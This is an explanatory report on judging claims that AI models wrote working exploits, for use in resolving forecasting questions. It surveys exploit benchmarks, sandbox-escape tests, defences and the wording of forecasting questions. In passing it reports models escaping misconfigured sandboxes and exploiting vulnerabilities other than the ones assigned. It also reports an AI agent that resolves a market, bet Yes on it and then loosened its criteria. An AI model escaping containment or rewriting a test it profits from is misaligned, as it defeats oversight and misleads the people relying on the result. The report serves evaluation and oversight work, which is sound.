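# Verifying claims that an AI wrote a working exploit, for resolving forecasting questions

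## What does it mean to say that an AI wrote a working exploit?

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access, such as to another person's files or to an administrator's control over a machine. Writing one for a well-defended program, such as a web browser, has long taken years of specialised training. Large language models can now do some of this work. Forecasting platforms, websites where people put probabilities on future events, ask when an AI will break into a particular product and whether it will do so alone. The resolver, the person or panel who decides whether a claim meets the terms of the question, may have little to go on except a company's blog post. Such posts use terms like "exploited" and "proof of concept", which have more than one meaning in security writing.

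### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, each electronic lock in a hotel might run a small program that reads a guest's card and decides whether to draw back the bolt. If the program mishandles cards that carry a very long guest name, that mistake is a vulnerability. It may go unnoticed for years.

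Suppose a guest with a very long name holds a card up to a hotel lock, and the lock freezes with the door still shut. This is a crash. If a technician then works out the cause and makes a card that freezes the lock every time, that card is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers the vulnerability. This card still doesn't open the door. A working exploit would be a card that opens room 412 for someone who never rented it. An attack happens only when a thief uses that card to enter a stranger's room in a real hotel.

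Most of the difficulty in writing an exploit lies between crashing a program and taking control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work into 16 separately checked abilities, grouped in five tiers: reaching the flawed code, triggering the flaw, changing some of the program's memory, changing any of its memory, and running code of the attacker's choice. Lee and Brumley criticize earlier benchmarks that counted a crash as success. They tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' programs inside the Chrome browser. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and crashed it, but only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ran code of its own choosing, and it did so on a single flaw. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then closed to the public, did so on 18.

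In a plain-language account for Bugcrowd, a security company, Brumley wrote that a new exploit that takes full control of V8 earns at least $10,000, even when the flaw is already public. He also credited GPT-5.5 with full control on two flaws, while the paper reports only one, so a resolver who relies on a count should decide beforehand which document to use. Some flaws can cause a crash but can't be developed into an exploit.

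### Words that security people use differently

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. An N-day is one already disclosed or patched but still present on some machines. If a vendor releases a fix on Monday and a company needs three weeks to install it everywhere, the machines still waiting for the fix have an N-day. Anyone who compares the old program with the new one can see what changed, so an AI that starts from a patch has an easier task than one that must find the flaw first. An N-day exploit can still do just as much damage to an unpatched machine.

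A mitigation is a built-in defence that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit. The hotel might fit a second bolt that the card reader cannot move, or locks that store their settings somewhere new after each restart. Software has close equivalents in sandboxes, which confine a program so that damage inside it does not spread, and in randomised memory addresses. (The American cybersecurity agency CISA uses "mitigation" for something else, a temporary measure that users apply while they wait for a fix.)

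"Proof of concept" (PoC) causes more trouble because sources use the term differently. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a PoC "is not yet an exploit". In their Firefox tests, Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of 18 patched flaws but exploits for only 8. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* uses the term for code that would allow exploitation when someone runs it, which is closer to a working exploit.

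CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* records that older versions of CVSS, the standard severity scale, had separate grades for proof-of-concept code, which might need heavy reworking by a skilled attacker, and functional code, which works in most situations. The current version has only "unreported", "proof-of-concept" and "attacked". A resolver who looks up a flaw's grade today can learn that someone has published code for it, but not whether the code does more than crash the program.

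"Exploited" has an official meaning in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw only on reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, or tried to. Security research and PoCs don't count, so an exploit that has worked only in a laboratory does not qualify a flaw for the catalogue. Relatively few flaws are exploited in this sense. CISA's *BOD 22-01* puts the share that attackers had used at under 4%, though this is an older figure from data going back to 2019. A question about whether an AI "exploited" a flaw has to specify whether a laboratory demonstration counts or only a real attack.

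### Four claims in one sentence

"An AI wrote a working exploit" combines four claims: the exploit works, it works on the stated target, the AI wrote it, and no person supplied the decisive part. Any of these can be true while another is false.

An exploit can work in a test environment but fail against the software people actually use. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described an exploit that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote for a flaw in Firefox, and they made clear that it worked only in a test environment, where a layer of protection was missing. *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), shows how much such protections can matter. The researchers gave AI systems 898 real vulnerabilities to exploit. With standard mitigations off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157. The researchers then switched the mitigations on for those 157, and 45 were still exploited.

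The stated target may also be a particular vulnerability. In ExploitGym, each test machine held a secret that only unauthorised code could reach. Mythos Preview obtained the secret 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different vulnerability from the one assigned. The victim is compromised either way, but if a forecasting question names the vulnerability, its resolution depends on which one the exploit used.

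An exploit can work and meet every other criterion even if the AI didn't write it. An AI system with internet access, or with a good enough memory of its training data, may submit an exploit that a person published years ago. Wang and colleagues had a second AI read through each successful run partly to catch this.

An AI may write every line of an exploit and still rely on a person for the decisive part. A hint is information from a person, given before or during the AI's work, that narrows its search. By default, ExploitGym gives the AI a description of the vulnerability and an input that already triggers it. This is a sensible way to measure whether an AI can turn a crash into control of the target, but a poor basis for saying that the AI broke in by itself, because someone else had found the flaw and a way to trigger it.

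An AI can work alone on the right target and still produce something that only crashes the target or that succeeds one time in fifty.

Testing whether an exploit works takes different evidence from establishing whether an AI wrote it and how much help it had. Anyone with a faithful copy of the target can run the code and see whether it works there, but that doesn't show who wrote it. For authorship and help, a resolver needs the transcript, which is the full record of the AI system's prompts, outputs and tool use. The resolver also needs details of the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Scaffolds are mostly human work, and they may change results. GPT-5.5's one full success in ExploitBench came when it ran inside its maker's command-line tool. On the same flaw, it fell just short in the plainer set-up that Lee and Brumley used for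 every model. One flaw is weak evidence that the tool made the difference, but a claim about GPT-5.5 is still different from a claim about GPT-5.5 in that tool, and people often make the first using evidence for the second.

### Who decides, and by what rules

A resolver must check whichever of the four claims the question asked about. A forecasting question usually has a headline ("Will X happen by date Y?"), some background, and resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the outcome. On Metaculus, one of the larger platforms, the background is there to inform forecasters, and only the criteria determine how the question resolves. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, reasoning that if two careful readers understand them differently, at least one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. In its checklist for question writers, Metaculus adds that the headline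 should claim neither more nor less than the criteria do.

Only the platform's administrators can resolve a question. A yes-or-no question can resolve as yes, no, ambiguous or annulled, and the last two matter a good deal for exploits. Administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when the facts are too uncertain. For example, a company might report that its AI broke into a phone but release neither the code nor the transcript, and outsiders might disagree about what happened. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the question is not. For example, everyone might accept that an AI exploited a browser's engine running separately from the browser, but the criteria might mention only "the browser". Forecasters receive no score in either case.

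Administrators can also clarify a question while it is open, though they hesitate if the change would hurt people who have already forecast, and they can reverse a wrong resolution. For unusually important questions, Metaculus may appoint a Resolution Council, one or more people with authority to decide the resolution. Metaculus also warns that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No. This matters for exploits because exploit writers often have good reasons to keep their code private, so a No may mean only that nobody produced the evidence.

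On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, whoever creates a question resolves it and may use their own judgement. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. The same exploit could therefore count on one site and not on the other without anyone having made a mistake.

### A headline that joins different things

On 11 November 2026 a security company called Anyday published the announcement *"No Public PoC" Is Dead*. The company had given the public advisories and patches for several hundred vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). According to the announcement's summary, the model "exploited" more than 200 of the vulnerabilities, "reaching at least a reproducible crash".

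Those two phrases describe different steps. A reproducible crash is only a proof of concept. "At least" means that some results went further, but Anyday didn't say how many. The figure it stressed most, that 80% of the working exploits had no public counterpart, is therefore a percentage of an unknown total. The number of exploits in the strict sense could be anywhere from a handful to close to 200. The ExploitBench results are a reason not to assume the high end, since models there crashed their targets far more often than they took control of them, though GLM-5.3 is newer than that benchmark.

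Anyday described one case in detail, a flaw in Linux's networking code that dated from 2018 and was fixed in June 2026. The result went well beyond a crash, since an ordinary user of the machine could gain an administrator's powers. Anyday wrote that GLM-5.3 "reproduced the bug", but that "our pipeline" reached the higher privileges. Most readers will take the pipeline to be just a scaffold around the same model, and it may be, but it may also include other tools or steps that Anyday's engineers wrote for this kind of flaw. Nobody outside the company can tell without a transcript, so the case is better evidence that the exploit works than that the AI wrote it or that no person supplied the decisive part. Anyday also quoted the flaw's official severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which assumes an attacker coming in over a network, but the result it reported was local and required an existing account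 on the machine.

None of this makes the announcement false. Anyday's account, if accurate, would be enough for a Yes on whether an open-weight model could turn 200 patches into crashes. It would not be enough to resolve whether such a model had written a working exploit for Chrome, because Chrome appears only in the list of programs where the model reached "at least" a crash. Anyday offers the code to defenders whose identity it has verified, so some outsiders could check individual cases.

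### What is no longer in doubt

By late 2026, AI systems can clearly write working exploits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, reported that GLM 5.3, the model Anyday used, built web pages that stole a file from the visitor's computer on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November, describes an autonomous pipeline that in one run validated 948 Linux flaws of the kind that let ordinary users gain greater privileges, and wrote patches for them. Google has also reported that criminals have AI-built exploits, including a zero-day exploit (Rowe 2026, *Google Reports a First*) and a tool for turning patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). The remaining questions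 are which targets AI can exploit, how reliably, and with how much human help, and the Firefox experiment raises all three. The same model failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. On Firefox it had up to 48 hours to find each exploit, and a forecaster would want to know how many attempts failed for each one that worked. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but only after Ament and colleagues had spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic copy of the target for the model to practise on, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that preparation counts as help.

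## How have forecasting questions on AI hacking been worded, and what did they leave undecided?

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about AI hacking has to settle disputes like that one in advance, usually in a few lines. Few questions so far have been directly about exploits. Most are about something related that is easier to observe, such as a newly discovered flaw, a benchmark score or a damaging attack.

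### Credit for a discovery

Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* runs until the end of 2026. As first written, it resolves Yes if a CVE report, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, credits an AI agent with autonomously finding a new vulnerability. The agent must have done its own analysis rather than assisted a human. The software must be in real use, so contest puzzles and deliberately flawed practice programs don't count.

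The outcome depended on what "credited" meant. A trader asked whether a discovery would count if the official report named a human, but that human wrote elsewhere that the agent had made it. Under a clarification of 14 February 2026, it would count if the agent "demonstrably did the core discovery work", and a blog post or paper documenting the agent's role is sufficient evidence.

This changed the question a good deal, because anyone can look up a name in a public record, but deciding who did the "core discovery work" takes judgement, and the evidence may come from the company that built the agent. The new rule is arguably closer to what forecasters wanted to know, since the name on the record is a poor guide to who found the flaw. But it leaves open how much a person may contribute, for example by choosing where the agent should look. The market also doesn't require an exploit. By April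 2026 the price of Yes had reached 90%.

The creator, who will also resolve the market, had a bet on it. "Market creator here, taking YES at 49%", the creator wrote, and called the market "a question about attribution norms more than capability". The trader's query was a reply to that comment, so the creator appears to have bought Yes first and then made Yes easier to reach. The purchase was only 15 units of play money, and the creator announced it openly, so this hardly looks like a scheme, but it is still a conflict of interest because the creator gains from a Yes and can rewrite the test for one. The creator is Terminator2, an AI agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 with occasional direction from a human, and it will decide whether an AI agent deserves the credit unless Manifold's moderators step in.

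Other question writers have handled this conflict of interest differently. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* trades in the market and has a $1,000 side bet on No, but three judges, agreed on beforehand, will decide the outcome. On a Manifold market about serious damage to a major company, the creator promised not to trade but kept full discretion over the result. Eli Lifland explains in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard of a large survey on AI progress because he was in charge of resolving it. The three judges look like the best protection, because a promise not to trade removes the financial stake but still leaves the decision to one person, and anonymity removes only the prestige of a high rank.

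### "The bulk of the intellectual work"

Manifold's *400-point pwn solved by an LLM by 2025* comes closest to requiring an exploit. "Pwn" is slang for the exploit-writing part of a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams break into programs prepared for the contest to retrieve hidden text, the flag. In most contests that qualify teams for the finals at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, pwn challenges are worth from 100 points for begin“level” problems to 400 for those hard enough to eliminate weaker teams. The market required a large language model (LLM) to do "the bulk of the intellectual work" on a 400-point challenge.

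The creator clarified that phrase in two ways. The model may use outside tools to calculate and to run code, so a model that operates a debugger and interprets the results still counts. If a person provides "most of the insight via careful prompting", the result doesn't count. Much real work with AI falls between these two cases. Suppose a person tells the model which part of the program contains the flaw, and the model does the rest. Whether the person or the model did the bulk of the work could depend on how hard the flaw was to find. Two resolvers with the same transcript could disagree, because the creator never explained whether to measure work by time, difficulty or something else.

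The rule on timing is even vaguer. A solution produced after the contest "may or may not count", depending on whether someone could plausibly have managed it during a 48-hour competition. The criteria don't cover the fact that other teams may have published their solutions by then. This market does leave less room than most of the others to argue about whether an exploit worked, because the contest's organisers prepare both the program and the flag.

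A 2026 Manifold market defined independence more carefully, though it was about fixing a flaw, not exploiting one. *Will GPT-5.3-Codex (or successor) independently fix a critical security vulnerability* concerned a flaw in the model's own code or training infrastructure, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. The model had to detect the flaw without a tip from a person or an outside report, fix it without human direction, and validate the fix "without human verification". A resolver can check each of these steps against a transcript. But the last step is hard to reconcile with the market's evidence rule, which allowed only official statements from OpenAI or credible technical documentation. A company would probably want an engineer to check a critical fix before vouching for it publicly. If no qualifying evidence appeared by the deadline, the market would resolve No.

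### Attacks that use AI

In September 2023, Metaculus asked in *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* whether a major attack would use LLMs "in some important way" before 2025. The criteria require credible reports that such an attack killed someone, caused at least $10 million of damage, or stopped a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million from performing its basic functions. The same criteria appear in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a parallel market that follows the Metaculus result.

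The question's headline includes the phrase "in some important way", but those criteria do not. Only the criteria count on Metaculus, so any use of a language model, even to translate a ransom note, would arguably have been enough. A Manifold trader asked whether phishing emails (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access) would count if a model wrote them on a scale that no small team could match, but nobody answered. The question resolved No, with the combined forecast of 129 people at 0.4%, so the meaning of the phrase has remained unclear since 2023.

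The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) had far longer criteria, most of them strict. The attack had to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 named countries before 1 July 2026, for instance through an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million. A government, a major security firm or a similar body had to attribute it to a state. Espionage alone didn't count, which excluded the example in the question's background section, a spying campaign disclosed by Anthropic in which AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work for a Chinese state-sponsored group.

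The standard for AI's role was much looser. Attackers had to use AI "in a substantial way", but AI-written phishing emails qualified, and credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-assisted" or something similar was sufficient proof. People apply such labels readily. For example, in a survey cited in the background section, half the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations reported an AI-powered attack in the past year.

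The question resolved No, after a final crowd forecast of 4%. This is very weak evidence about whether AI can write working exploits, because the answer would still have been No if an AI had written one for a power grid's control software and no outage had followed. The answer could also have been Yes without an AI-written exploit, for example if a state had shut down a hospital using a ten-year-old exploit and one AI-written email.

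Some surveys avoid the problem by asking only about harm. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected forecasts of the cybercrime losses that the FBI reports, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $31 billion in 2026 if AI advances rapidly and $25 billion if it advances slowly. Anyone will be able to check these forecasts against the FBI's total, but that total covers many kinds of online crime. Many respondents also expected deception, such as deepfakes, to be a main cause of growth, so the total will be weak evidence of who or what is writing exploits.

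### "Comparable" to Mythos

The Manifold market *Stephen Casper*, named after an AI safety researcher, is about whether a system with "comparable cyber capabilities" to Claude Mythos will be widely available by the end of 2026. The comparison covers vulnerability research, exploit development and offensive operations, all at roughly the level Mythos had demonstrated by April 2026.

The criteria don't specify a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark could decide the outcome. Mythos Preview's large lead in ExploitBench was in taking control of its targets, so the publicly available models would look much closer to it on a test that only counted crashes. If experts reach no clear consensus, the question resolves by the "preponderance of evidence", which in practice the question's creator judges.

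"Widely available" is also unclear. Access through a company's servers is enough. But the market has no rule for a model that can write exploits and refuses to do so for ordinary customers, or for one that only some nationalities may use. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026.

An AI wrote this market's description, which still ends with a notice to verify everything and edit as needed. The description calls Mythos "a capability-demonstration project or system", which suggests that the AI lacked information about what Mythos was. Traders nevertheless put Yes at 90% in June 2026.

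### Which aids count on a benchmark

The most careful rules on what an AI may use come from a survey by AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI. In the survey, 421 people predicted the best score that AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). One benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, each of which took the fastest human team between two minutes and 25 hours. The organisers tied the question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024, so later changes to the benchmark couldn't affect it.

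Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* uses the same rules, with AI Digest as its source. An AI system may have tools and a scaffold, provided they give it no systematic advantage over the human contestants, such as internet access that the humans lacked. Its computing may cost no more than a person's wages for the same task. The system gets at most ten automatically graded attempts. The organisers may adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that the model's training data contained the tasks and that this substantially raised the score.

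The limit of ten was a judgement call, made because contest teams can generally submit several answers but not an unlimited number. For a benchmark that tests software repair, Binksmith and colleagues allowed only one attempt in the same survey, and rejected a score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 because it was the best of five. They reasoned that working engineers usually can't see the tests their repair will have to pass. Both limits give the AI roughly as many attempts as a person doing that job would get. This standard is harder to apply to exploits, because an attacker with a private copy of the target can try as often as money allows.

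*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses the same ten attempts and cost limit but applies them to the best model inside any AI company, released or not, so outsiders cannot resolve its forecast.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the survey question resolved at 82%, against a median forecast of 62%. However, some of the results traders cited didn't cover all 40 tasks. One trader on an earlier copy of the Manifold market pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's result covered only 37 because of infrastructure limits, and another quoted results out of 39. A score of 82% corresponds to 32 tasks out of 39, while the nearest possible scores out of 40 are 80% and 82.5%. The missing task made no difference to the market, because its answers were ranges and one of them was 30 to 34 tasks, but it could have mattered in a question with a sharp threshold.

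Epoch AI also suggests that forecasters went too low partly because they expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores. Any question that depends on companies' own reports is partly about what they will choose to publish. Another survey question was explicitly about reporting: whether OpenAI would report a model with a "Medium" or higher cybersecurity risk. It resolved Yes without difficulty when OpenAI gave that grade to its Deep Research system. But after OpenAI replaced its grading scheme in April 2025, a parallel question on persuasion could no longer be resolved.

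### The "elite exploit"

The most exact description of an exploit comes from a risk study. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, wanted to know how much damage would follow if AI helped more people build worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. They define an "elite exploit" by four features:

- It needs no action from the victim, not even a visit to a web page.
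- It lets the attacker run any code on the machine from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers.
- It is effective against more than ten million systems.

This is precise enough to exclude some impressive work, such as the Firefox exploits that GLM 5.3 built. Those required the victim to open a web page, and the demonstrated result was a stolen file. Halstead and Righetti warn that some people use "zero-click" for attacks that need a page visit, so the term alone wouldn't have settled whether these exploits qualify. "Effective" is less precise. The definition includes no success rate and leaves unclear whether patched machines count towards the ten million.

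A survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026 included security experts and forecasters with strong track records, with 17 to 21 people in each round. It posed the condition that a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. This condition measures how much AI helps people, so human involvement is part of the design.

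The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative, because Mythos arrived after the survey. But they don't consider the bar met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. That reason depends on their background assumption that anyone can download the model. A resolver who had only the one-sentence condition would look for a study instead. That study might not exist until long after the ability does, because paying dozens of hackers for three months is expensive.

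### Where the gaps are

| Question | Target | Test of success | Human help | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered vulnerability (Manifold) | Any software in real use | New flaw with a CVE number | AI does the "core discovery work" | Blog post or paper |
| 400-point challenge (Manifold) | Any 400-point contest program | Solving the challenge | AI does "the bulk" | None named |
| Major attack using LLMs (Metaculus) | Any | Death, damage or lost functions | No rule | "Credible sources" |
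| State-attributed attack (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | Infrastructure in 19 countries | Measurable disruption | No limit | Press for AI's role, named types of body for the state's |
| Comparable to Mythos (Manifold) | None | "Comparable" performance | "Automated, end-to-end" | Expert consensus, or the balance of evidence |
| Cybench score (Manifold) | 40 fixed tasks | Tasks solved | No unfair advantage over humans | AI Digest |
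| Elite exploits (Halstead and Righetti) | More than ten million systems | Administrator's control, no action by the victim | Expected | An unspecified study |

None of the seven entries sets a minimum level of reliability, so the table has no column for it. Cybench's ten attempts limit how many times an AI may try a task, and the 25% in the worm study is a share of hackers. Neither number measures how often a finished exploit works, so an exploit that succeeds once in fifty runs could pass.

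The words "core" and "bulk" make the limit on human help depend on a proportion, but the questions don't say how to measure it. The Cybench rule is easier to apply because it compares the AI's aids with those of an actual group of people. Naming a source of proof makes a question easier to resolve but doesn't make the answer more reliable. For example, a question that accepts a blog post as proof sets a clear standard, but a company can meet it by writing one.

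The questions with the clearest tests of success are the least related to exploit writing. Deaths, outages and CVE numbers are fairly easy to confirm, but none of them requires an AI to have written an exploit. Failing to name a target may do more harm than it appears to, because a claimant can pick the easiest one afterwards. If a question accepts "any software in real use", a flaw in a neglected add-on with a few hundred users counts as much as a flaw in Chrome.

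## Which details of the target must a question fix?

A question that names only "Chrome" could mean last year's version or today's, on a phone or a laptop, with its protections on or off. The question must therefore include a target specification, which is the exact software version, build, settings, hardware and mitigations against which a resolver judges an exploit. It must also specify where the attacker starts, what the victim must do and what the exploit must achieve. Changing any of these details can change the answer from Yes to No.

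### Version, build and settings

The version matters because vendors fix flaws, so an exploit for Firefox 147 may be useless against Firefox 148. Two builds of the same version can also differ, because programmers choose options when they compile source code into a program that a computer can run. An exploit for one build may fail on another that has the same flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes exploits that the model wrote for kernels, the cores of operating systems. It warns that recompiling a kernel with different settings would probably break these exploits "for boring reasons".

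Developers often test on builds with extra checks, which can make a flaw look easier or harder to exploit than it is in the release build that users get. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The input known to trigger it crashed a debug build but produced only a harmless error in the release build, so GPT-5.4 had to find another way to trigger the flaw before it could exploit it. For ordinary programs, the researchers started with test builds that shut down at the first memory error, which prevents exploitation, so they rebuilt every program without those checks. A question about real software should therefore specify the release build.

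Settings are what a user or administrator can change after installation. For example, some Linux machines let ordinary users create "user namespaces", closed-off environments where they have powers normally reserved for administrators. This exposes more of the kernel to attack. Google pays for Linux kernel exploits through a programme called kernelCTF. Under an earlier version of its rules, an exploit for one group of targets earned $21,000 if it used neither user namespaces nor another often-attacked feature, and half that if it used either.

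Poor settings can also make a target much easier to exploit. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, describes tests by outside partners in which the model was very good at escaping from sandboxes with known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and modern patches, it found no novel exploit. Whether "an AI escaped from a sandbox" was true therefore depended on how the sandbox had been set up.

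### Defences on or off

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, gives the clearest measure of how much defences matter. It contains 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The researchers can switch defences on or off for each vulnerability. All three groups have randomised memory addresses, and each also has one defence of its own, such as V8's internal sandbox or a ban on user namespaces.

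The table shows how many tasks each model solved with these defences off, and how many of those it solved again when Wang and colleagues switched them on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
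| Four other models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

All seven models wrote working exploits with the defences off, but only three did with them on. Of the two leading models, Mythos Preview kept almost half of its V8 successes with the defences on and GPT-5.5 kept only a ninth, but GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel. The answer to a question about which model is the best exploit writer could therefore depend on the kind of target as well as on the defences.

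No model retried the tasks it had failed, so the totals on the right are not scores out of 898. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, since a model that solves a task once won't necessarily solve it again under the same conditions. But chance is unlikely to explain most of a fall from 120 to 21.

### An engine is not a browser

Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had written working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, Mythos Preview attacked the engine in a test program that imitated one of Firefox's page-handling processes but lacked the sandbox that Firefox puts around such a process, along with other layers of defence.

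Anthropic's system card adds most of what a resolver would need:

- The target was the engine of Firefox 147, run as a program by itself. Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws.
- The model started from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found.
- It had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript alone can't do.
- It made 250 attempts, five for each group of crashes.

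The system card also reports that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Across that test and a second version with those two flaws removed, Mythos Preview used four flaws in total. The 181 figure therefore counts successful runs, not distinct flaws. It would be enough for a question about "100 working exploits for Firefox's engine" but not for one about "100 exploited vulnerabilities".

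The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that the target was not Firefox, that another model had found the bugs, and that users already had the patches. These points are correct, and Anthropic had disclosed them. The test was meant to show what the model could do with crashes it already had. The post misses this purpose when it mocks 250 runs as tiny for fuzzing, which finds crashes by feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs.

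In the later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports 245 successes out of 250 in the same set-up. The browser's sandbox was still missing, so these results are not evidence that the model can escape one.

Other tests cover only the sandbox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists some Firefox bugs that are sandbox escapes. The reports on these bugs assume that an attacker has already used another flaw to take over the sandboxed process. To take over Firefox from a web page, an attacker would need both kinds of exploit, working together on the same version.

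A question that mentions a sandbox should say which one it means. V8 has an internal sandbox that confines damage to part of the engine's memory, and Chrome puts a separate one around the whole process that runs a page. ExploitBench, the V8 benchmark, keeps the internal sandbox on but tests V8 without a browser around it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) compare the benchmark's top level to controlling a whole browser tab. A company could truthfully write that its AI had exploited V8 "with the sandbox enabled", and many readers would conclude that the AI had broken out of Chrome.

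An exploit for an engine is still a serious result. V8 also runs inside Microsoft's Edge browser, server software and desktop applications such as Slack and Discord, with different protections around it in each. Hacking contests treat partial browser exploits as a separate achievement. At Pwn2Own, for example, organisers pay up to $75,000 for an exploit that controls only the process that displays a page (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*).

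Carlini and colleagues also describe a browser exploit that came much closer to a full takeover. It combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. But in April they did not name the browser or its version, because most of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. A resolver at that time had detailed conditions for the component exploits but almost none for the whole-browser exploit.

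### Where the attacker starts

The phrase "gained administrator rights" can describe exploits that differ greatly in difficulty and danger. Carlini and colleagues describe one that let anyone who could reach a FreeBSD file server over the network take full control of it without logging in. Others they describe gave full control of a Linux machine, but only to someone who could already run programs on it as an ordinary user.

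Contest rules are a good source of wording for these details. At the Irish Pwn2Own hacking contest in October 2026, the security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative offered $300,000 for taking over an iPhone 17 remotely and $75,000 for doing so through the USB port of a locked phone. "Remotely" included attacks over near-field communication, which is used for contactless payment and works over a few centimetres. A question writer who imagines an attacker in another country should therefore write "over the internet". For smart-home devices, the rules excluded any attack that required pressing a button on the device or using a PIN printed on it.

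The question also needs to define what the victim does, because otherwise two resolvers could count the clicks in the same demonstration differently. For WhatsApp, the contest paid $300,000 for a "zero-click" exploit and $200,000 for a "one-click" exploit. A zero-click attack could begin with the attacker's number in the victim's contacts and their conversation already open on the victim's phone. A one-click attack could take several taps if they amounted to one logical action, such as opening a file and dismissing the warning that follows. An exploit that needed the victim to accept a call and then share the screen was not valid, because those counted as two actions.

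A question should specify the hardware even when the target is software. Some mitigations are built into the processor, so an exploit that works on an older laptop may fail on a newer one with the same version of Windows. Manufacturers have also sold phones under the same name with different chips in different countries. The Zero Day Initiative names the phone models in its public Pwn2Own rules but gives contestants details such as the chipset only when they register. A forecasting question that refers only to "Pwn2Own rules" would therefore leave out part of the specification.

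### What the exploit must achieve

Even "exploited the kernel" can describe very different results. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI succeeds if it achieves one specified step towards control, such as learning a secret memory address or changing monitored memory. Given a proof of concept that triggers the flaw, Opus 4.6 solved 23 of 25 Linux tasks. ExploitGym also supplies an input that triggers the flaw, but it requires the AI to break out of a restricted environment and gain kernel-level control. Opus 4.6 solved one of its 193 Linux tasks.

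The two benchmarks use different flaws, tools and limits, so the required result can't explain the whole gap. But a question on whether Opus 4.6 "can usually exploit known Linux kernel flaws" could resolve either way, depending on which benchmark the resolver picked.

The required result also has to suit the other parts of the specification. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan (January 2026), describes an experiment that handled this well. Heelan gave agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and challenged them to exploit it in six scenarios, each with its own protections, constraints and goal. One constraint prohibited fixed memory positions in the exploit, which makes it harder to write an exploit that works on only one copy of the program. The goals included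 opening a command line, writing a file and connecting to an attacker's server.

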